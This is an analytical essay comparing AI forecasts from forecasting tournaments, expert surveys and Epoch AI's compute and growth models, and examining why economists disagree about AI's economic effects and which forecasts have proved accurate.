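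After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly about AI by 2070. One question was whether there would be cheap AI systems that fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. Another was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Comparing the answers with the results of Epoch AI's model divides the gap between the model and the crowd into parts.

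| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach with Epoch AI's inputs | 76% | 76% |
| Direct Approach with the group's own inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer: AI that substitutes for human labour | 13% | 25% |
| Direct answer: a year of growth above 15% | 3.75% | 16% |

The fall from 76% to 53% is due only to the superforecasters' lower inputs, because both rows use the same model. The fall from 53% to 13% reflects their other reasons for doubting the model. They may have thought that the computing requirement was too low, that computation alone would not be enough, or that a war or regulation would intervene. The last fall, from 13% to 3.75%, mainly reflects doubt that AI able to replace workers would make the economy grow that fast.

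Hadshar and the institute compared the model's 53% with the 3.75%. But the Direct Approach estimates when AI will perform a transformative task as well as people do, which is closer to the question about labour, so the 13% for that question is the fairer comparison.

The lower inputs cut the superforecasters' forecast by 23 percentage points, disbelief in the model cuts it by a further 40, and doubt about growth cuts it by another 9. The last fall looks small in percentage points because it starts from a low probability. In odds, the three falls are factors of 2.8, 7.5 and 3.8. Disbelief in the model causes the largest fall on both measures, for the experts as well as the superforecasters.

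The sizes of the steps also depend on their order. Suppose a superforecaster gives the model a 25% chance of being right and thinks that, if it is wrong, AI will not replace human labour by 2070. With the group's own inputs, this person's forecast is 0.25 × 53%, or about 13%, which matches the group's actual answer. With Epoch AI's inputs, it is 0.25 × 76%, or 19%. Switching to the group's lower inputs therefore reduces this person's forecast by only 6 points, compared with 23 for someone who fully accepts the model.

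Differences between the samples seem to matter less. In the survey, 78 superforecasters answered the question about labour, but only about 32 had forecast the model's inputs. When Hadshar and the institute used only forecasts from people who also took the survey, the model's result rose from 53% to 54%.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists other answers from the same groups. During the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and 75% by 2100. A straight line between those two points gives about 42% for 2070. Using that figure instead of the 13% would reduce the gap from the model's 53% from 40 points to 11. Bostrom might call something AGI that couldn't replace every worker, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

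Some of the survey answers also contradict each other. About 26% of the superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Their median estimate of the chance of a year of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion.

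The effect of the growth rates is better established than the effect of disbelief in the model, because it comes from running one model twice. The estimate for disbelief depends on which of several conflicting answers reflects what the forecasters thought.

### The doubling time behind a forecast

One can put a crowd's forecast into a model, or work backward and calculate which value of a model's parameter would have produced the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey allows the backward calculation because it asked about METR's 80% time horizon for two different dates.

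From 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, the experts' median of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, 8.4 months later, implies a doubling time of

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 8.4 / 1.18 ≈ 7 months.

They forecast an 8-hour horizon in 2030, which leaves 56 months for 2.4 doublings, or 23 months per doubling. The table shows the same calculation for all three groups, counting to the end of each forecast year.

| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time |
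|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 23 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 13 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 58 months |

Kokotajlo was using a four-month doubling time that spring, which gives 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. The experts' seven-month doubling time is METR's long-run figure, so for 2026 they and Kokotajlo disagreed about which period's trend to extrapolate. The experts' forecast for 2030 fits neither trend, because it implies 18 months per doubling even if measured to the start of that year, and longer if measured to the end.

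On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, slightly more than double the 1.5 hours from 18 days earlier. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached that level around the start of December. Doubling every four months would have taken until late August. To match the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, the horizon had to grow only another 10% in almost eight months.

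One result isn't enough to establish a new doubling time. The record jumps only when METR tests a better system, and an unusually strong one can put it ahead of the trend for a while. But the result counts against the experts' longer forecast. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from May, it would reach 6.7 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in February 2027.

The working-week horizon from METR's November results is probably the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was roughly ten times as long as its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds, the 80% horizon in the November results would be about four hours, somewhat above the experts' median, but the ratio may differ for newer systems and longer tasks.

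### Expecting growth to slow

In their written summaries, many XPT teams expected fast growth to slow to a more normal rate. Forecasters who predicted lower spending usually started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Those who predicted higher spending picked a level that a technology company or a government could afford and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards it. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and others mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google.

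Another team pointed out that the growth measured up to 2018 would have put the cost of the largest training run at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could pay. This was a good reason to reject that trend. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, and a later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months. But the limit on what companies could pay doesn't support growth as slow as the superforecasters expected. At 60% a year, the cost of the largest run would take about 18 years to grow from $60 million to Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP, so spending could have kept growing quickly for a long time.

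The forecasters may also have underestimated how much training already cost. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train by August 2022, so the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they made it. Few people outside OpenAI could have known this, because the company had not yet released GPT-4.

The teams reasoned in much the same way about algorithms. The efficiency of training an image classifier improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. One team thought such a rate is "often very hard to sustain" and usually falls back, although it granted that the technology was still young. Another calculated that the same rate would bring the total improvement to almost 10,000-fold by 2030.

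It can be reasonable to expect a return to slower growth when there is little evidence for a faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's first estimate that horizons had begun doubling every three to five months relied on only six data points. With so few points, forecasters should give the longer record some weight.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by December, as she explains on Planned Obsolescence. The best system then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She went a little higher in case the recent acceleration was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A four-month doubling time would turn five hours into 40 in a year, matching her 80th percentile, so she had considered the faster trend but thought it unlikely. A 12-hour measurement soon changed her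 mind, though its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Expecting bottlenecks

In 2022, several XPT teams expected a shortage of text to hold back language models. They cited DeepMind research showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Other teams expected diminishing returns, or thought companies had been spending on large models mostly to show off and would soon stop.

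LEAP's panelists have also disagreed about money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes some panelists who saw high company valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, and others who expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without needing more staff. The institute found that people who gave similar forecasts often had very different reasons for them. A crowd's median can therefore stay the same while news strengthens one group's argument and weakens another's.

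The best recent evidence about bottlenecks comes from METR's study of Anthropic, whose main conclusions Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI). METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

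Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A study of one company's research also can't rule out a financial bottleneck. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, Anthropic's researchers might stay just as productive until the computing power they expected failed to arrive.

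### Underestimating exponential growth

People are bad at extending exponential growth by intuition, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series. In some of the tests, two thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither being told about exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved people's answers.

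LEAP's pairs of forecasts allow a rough check for this bias. The simplest form of the mistake is to expect the horizon to grow by the same number of hours each month. The superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours for the end of 2026 implies growth of about 0.24 hours a month. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in mid-2028, and the superforecasters gave 2028 as the date. Their forecasts are therefore consistent with linear extrapolation, though they may have had other reasons for that date.

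Both groups' forecasts imply that the time horizon will gain fewer hours per year after 2026 than during it. A straight line through the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 reaches 8 hours in September 2028, but their median date was 2030. For the public, the line reaches 8 hours in the spring of 2029 instead of 2037. Someone who only mistook exponential growth for linear growth would have given an earlier date, so other beliefs, such as the expectation of a bottleneck, must have contributed.

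The bias is also a poor explanation for Cotra's low January forecast, since she did the exponential arithmetic and chose a doubling time close to the long-run one.

### Doubting the models

A forecaster may accept every trend in a model and still reject the date it predicts. Hadshar thinks the XPT forecasters would probably not have accepted the assumptions of either compute-based model. XPT teams wrote that scaling laws might stop holding, that AI might fail to generalise to new kinds of problem, and that the last steps to human ability might be the hardest. They also noted the poor record of earlier predictions about advanced AI, including Kurzweil's. This outside view gives a low probability without any calculation of computing power.

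In a later study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold if AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The median expert gave only 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%. Since the question assumed this capability, the forecasters must have doubted that it would speed up progress that much. That speedup is the feedback that makes the AI Futures Model's later stages so fast.

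METR's November results give some support to doubts about what time horizons measure. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment and have no automatic score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder when it takes years to learn whether the choice was good.

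The systems are improving at some of this work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every system had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to tell how fast the systems are improving.

Faisal also describes how the writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own employees' tasks, and estimated the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

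How much a gap of that size matters for a forecast date depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 41 is about 5.4 doublings, so if horizons on real work were also doubling every four months, they would reach any given level about 21 months after METR's did. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different levels, which suggests a fairly steady delay. But Naam thinks real-world ability is falling further behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If he is right, the delay is getting longer, and forecasters who gave later dates than METR's trend implied had a good reason, even if they misjudged the trend itself.

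## Why do growth models and economists disagree about AI's economic effects?

The XPT superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2100. They doubted that even AI able to replace workers would make the economy grow much faster. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds of widespread automation followed by "explosive growth" this century at about even. They also set a higher threshold, a year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak.

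Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, reasoned from standard models of economic growth. Other economists use similar models and estimate effects from AI that are too small to notice in a single year's figures. Some of the disagreement is therefore between models, not just between models and crowds.

### How automation could make growth accelerate

An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, and each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. If AI can do the workers' jobs, a company that needs more labour can buy more chips, so labour grows with investment, as machinery does.

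Doubling the machines and the AI workers should roughly double production, much as building a second copy of every factory would. Some of the extra output also pays for research, and every factory can use a better method once somebody has found it. Doubling the inputs can therefore more than double output. In its simplest form, the result is

dY/dt = aY^c,

where Y is output, a is a constant and c measures how output responds when all the inputs grow together. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of aY^(c−1). If c is 1, growth is constant. If c is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and output reaches infinity after 1/((c − 1)g₀) years, where g₀ is the growth rate at the start.

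No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop working before output gets that far, when land, energy or something else runs short. The equation also doesn't show that the acceleration would come soon. With c at 1.3, output becomes infinite after 111 years if growth starts at 3% a year, or after 33 years if it starts at 10%. The timing therefore depends heavily on how far growth jumps when AI first replaces workers.

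New ideas also get harder to find, which lowers c. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate of this effect from American data and found that c still exceeds 1 under fairly cautious assumptions. For c to exceed 1, doubling the machines and AI workers, with no new technology, would only have to raise output by about 60%.

They also calculated what would happen without technological progress. At 2023 hardware prices, and with a middle estimate of the brain's computation, an AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year by building more AI workers. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots for physical work.

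Some historical evidence supports the theory. For much of history, higher output allowed a larger population, more people had more ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. That feedback ended around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI workers would restore it. But records of the distant past are poor, and some economists think institutions explain growth better than population does.

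### GATE and its $25 trillion problem

Epoch AI built this feedback into its GATE model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025). Investment buys computing power and research into better chips and algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and some of that output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximizes total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

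In the model announced in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reports that annual growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks.

They then added three obstacles to the model: AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and workers who lost their jobs to AI never moved to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

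The model's results for the near future are much less believable. Its default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the ideal investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than the world spends on AI.

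Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons, such as fear of regulation or something investors can see that the model leaves out, but they can't tell which matters most. They conclude that the world may be investing too little. It is equally natural to conclude that the model overstates the returns, since investment is one of its few results that anyone can already check. GATE leaves out robots and the delay while companies adopt AI, which makes growth too fast, but it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. Epoch AI advises using the results to understand how the feedback works, not as precise predictions.

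### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is the total for the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a short formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

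According to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on the dispute, Daron Acemoglu limits AI's reach to about 5% of output. His estimated gain of 0.66% then implies an average cost saving of about 13% on the affected tasks. If AI did all these tasks for free, the same calculation would give a gain of only about 5% over the decade, so the small share of tasks matters more than the size of the saving.

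Acemoglu thinks 0.66% may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while much of the remaining work depends on context and has no objective measure of success. For example, it is easier to check whether AI has transcribed a recording correctly than whether it has taught a class well. The economist Anton Korinek argues that difficulty varies continuously, and that AI will keep learning to do harder tasks as it gets more computing power.

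The 5% share is now the most doubtful part of the estimate. It rests on what researchers knew about AI's uses in 2024, long before METR measured time horizons of a working week. Those horizons don't show what the right share is, but the formula gives large effects when its inputs are larger. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, productivity would rise by about 25%, or 2.3% a year over a decade.

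### Weak links

Multiplying the share of work AI affects by the saving on that work gives a good estimate for small changes. For large changes, the result also depends on how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with instant, free paperwork still needs nurses. Similarly, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but researchers still have to decide which matrix to invert.

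Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They measure the effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a lower value means that the scarcest tasks limit output more. If machines do a share s of the economy's work without limit and at no cost, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

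Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Thinking work that someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. At that elasticity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth if unlimited free AI did all of this work.

In this formula, the people and machines on the other tasks stay where they are. If the freed workers and equipment instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, as assumed in a similar calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case. GATE's default setting for labour tasks is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6.

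| Share automated | σ = 0.3, others stay put | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move | σ = 0.6, others stay put | σ = 0.6, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 32 | 316 |

The largest figures are unrealistic, because AI workers would cost money and be limited in number. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers. But the table shows how two economists who agree that AI will do 90% of all work can disagree by a factor of a hundred about the economic effect.

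The data don't settle the value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, and think very large gains are unlikely only if σ is below about a third. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just under that threshold. The estimates in Erdil and Besiroglu's range reflect how machines and people have substituted for each other in the past, which may be a poor guide to AI that can do almost anything a person can.

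Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which automation and research speed each other up, using two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines improve as they have across American private business, where their productivity at a given task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth then rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

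Therefore, even when weak links constrain growth strongly, they delay an explosion without ruling it out. The large gap between the two results comes from how fast machines improve. The paper's history of automation is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic".

### How quickly companies adopt AI

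A large gain produces fast growth only if it arrives quickly. Suppose automation makes output 1.8 times as large, as in one of the cases above. Spread over ten years, this adds about 6 percentage points to annual growth. Spread over forty years, the time electrification took according to AI Frontiers, it adds about 1.5.

Medicine shows why adoption can be slow. AI can read medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but hospitals that want to use it must deal with device regulations, insurance rules and unclear liability for mistakes. If AI transforms manufacturing and software but barely changes health care and education, spending will shift towards the slower sectors and hold back average growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

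AI might also speed up its own adoption by helping companies with compliance, which electricity could not do. Erdil and Besiroglu add that refusing a technology that could multiply output would be costly for countries. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but accept that it could delay it.

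### What economists and other groups expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public what AI would do to the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and the expert groups received $100 an hour. Only about 2.5% of the experts contacted ended up in the sample. Younger and European economists were more likely to take part, so the team weighted the answers to correct for this.

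Participants forecast economic growth first with no assumptions and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and do years of research in months or days, all as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly companies would use it. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and the superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

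The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in American GDP.

| Group | 2025–29, no assumption | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, no assumption | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test of views on explosive growth than those for 2025–29, because most of the earlier period would pass before AI reached the abilities in the rapid scenario. By the late 2040s, AI would have been able to do most work for at least fifteen years, yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%, less than in the American boom after the Second World War. The median of the economists' 90th-percentile forecasts was 7%. In GATE, growth was 12% with only 40% of tasks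 automated, even with all three obstacles included.

In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's prominent display of past growth rates may also have anchored people to them.

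Metaculus forecasters expect a larger effect, with world growth of about 7% five years after AGI, though only 35 people had answered that question and world growth is normally higher than American growth. Their forecast is still far below the 30% that counts as explosive growth.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Acemoglu and the growth modellers might agree about economics but have different kinds of AI in mind. Karger and colleagues tested this explanation on their own survey by pooling the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 and dividing the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts were, into four parts.

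| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Disagreement over the economic effects of a given level of AI was about fifty times as large as disagreement over how capable AI would be. Karger and colleagues conclude that the economists differed mainly over economics. Consistent with this, LEAP's panelists, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than the study's participants did but gave much the same economic forecasts.

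However, the 0.3% is small partly because economists expect rapid AI progress to have a modest effect. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. If that scenario adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving across this range changes the overall forecast by 0.13 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same move changes the forecast by nearly 4 points, so disagreement about AI would matter much more among people with that view.

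The scenarios were also broad. One economist may have pictured AI that barely met the description of rapid progress while another pictured far more capable AI, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. The calculation also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that unclear scenarios could weaken the contrast, but they found that participants' explanations mostly described similar AI.

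The finding is convincing for the economists in the study, but it doesn't extend easily to the dispute with Epoch AI's modellers, who differ from Acemoglu on both questions. His estimate covers ten years, with AI affecting 5% of output, whereas GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task.

### What data could separate the two sides

The growth rate can test the fastest models within a few years. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation, growth starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. If American growth stays near 2.5% until then, that simulation is wrong about the timing. Their slower simulation would be much harder to refute. Growth in that version follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them.

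Spending on tasks that AI makes cheaper would give earlier evidence about weak links. If AI cuts a task's price by 90% relative to other tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, relative spending on that task falls to about 20% of its former level, because people don't want much more of it. If σ is 0.6, relative spending falls only to about 40%. Software and translation could provide this evidence, although a single industry may not represent the whole economy.

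AI Frontiers suggests watching wages and AI adoption. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, that would support Acemoglu's view that AI struggles with harder tasks. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably doing those harder tasks too. Rapid adoption in health care would suggest that regulation and liability are weaker obstacles than sceptics think. In May 2026, fewer than 10% of American businesses were using AI in most sectors, and the pay gaps had not narrowed.

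The most important evidence for explosive growth would be research output that rises with computing power rather than with the number of researchers. AI Frontiers found no clear increase in patents per researcher by May, but patents can take years to reflect a change in how people do research. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development in at least one company. The estimate doesn't show a similar effect in drug development or manufacturing, where experiments take time however quickly AI plans them.

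## Which forecasts of AI have been closer to the outcome?

The XPT, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, is the most direct test of human forecasters against formulas. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' forecasts with two rules that need no expertise, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend.

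Individual forecasters beat neither the no-change rule nor the trend rule. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. That is a large gain, given that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations. But the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

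The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed a great deal, so the no-change rule must have done well on other subjects. The trend rule is also far simpler than the models that produce dates for AGI, because it extends a line by two or three years and needs no theory of what AGI requires. The XPT result shows that trend extrapolation is hard for a crowd to beat over a few years, but it does not directly support any model's date for AGI.

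### Where the XPT forecasters went wrong on AI

Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI progress that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
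| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The comparison is harsh because all four events happened, so no forecaster could have scored worse by expecting too much.

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect more progress in their own field, which could explain why they were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on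 climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

Forecasters also misjudged AI progress outside the XPT. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". A forecaster with reasonable uncertainty should expect such results occasionally, but not repeatedly.

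### A survey of 2025, one year later

Respondents to AI Digest's survey, most of whom already expected rapid progress, forecast benchmark results much more accurately. The table gives the outcomes that Epoch AI published. The last column shows the percentage of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome, which should be about 80% if people know how uncertain they are.

| Question | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
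|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
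| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the share that should have. The median forecasts were less accurate than they look. Measured in log-odds, the best systems improved nearly twice as much on Cybench as the median forecast implied, but only half as much on SWE-bench Verified. These errors roughly cancel out, so the group had no strong overall bias on benchmarks.

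The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because some respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that, a year early, o3's 24% already exceeded the earlier respondents' median for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Combining the two groups largely cancelled these errors and gave a forecast of 40%. OpenAI also measured the starting score itself, whereas Epoch AI measured the final one and had never got more than about 19% from o3.

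Some other outcomes are open to similar doubts. In its May check, AI Digest called the forecasters "bullish" about RE-Bench, but the final score was slightly above their median. That score covers only five of the seven tasks, and stronger systems than the one tested might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from rather different tests.

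On Cybench, several respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a good result might suggest a system was dangerous. Others didn't extrapolate the existing trend and thought the tasks looked hard.

Revenue was the biggest miss. Part of the error came from the form, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the form's figure. The same growth from the true total would give about $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains perhaps 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold and many respondents had written of it doubling or tripling.

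The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its systems were. The median respondent put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as guessing 50% each time, mainly because the figure for weapons was too low. Respondents had argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but they hadn't expected it to help beginners enough to meet the other part of OpenAI's definition.

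### Forecasts that events overtook early

LEAP's panelists started forecasting in 2025, mostly for the end of 2026 or later, and AI progress has already passed several of their forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and his own with the results. He recalls forecasting a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

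The panel's coding forecast became outdated even faster. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

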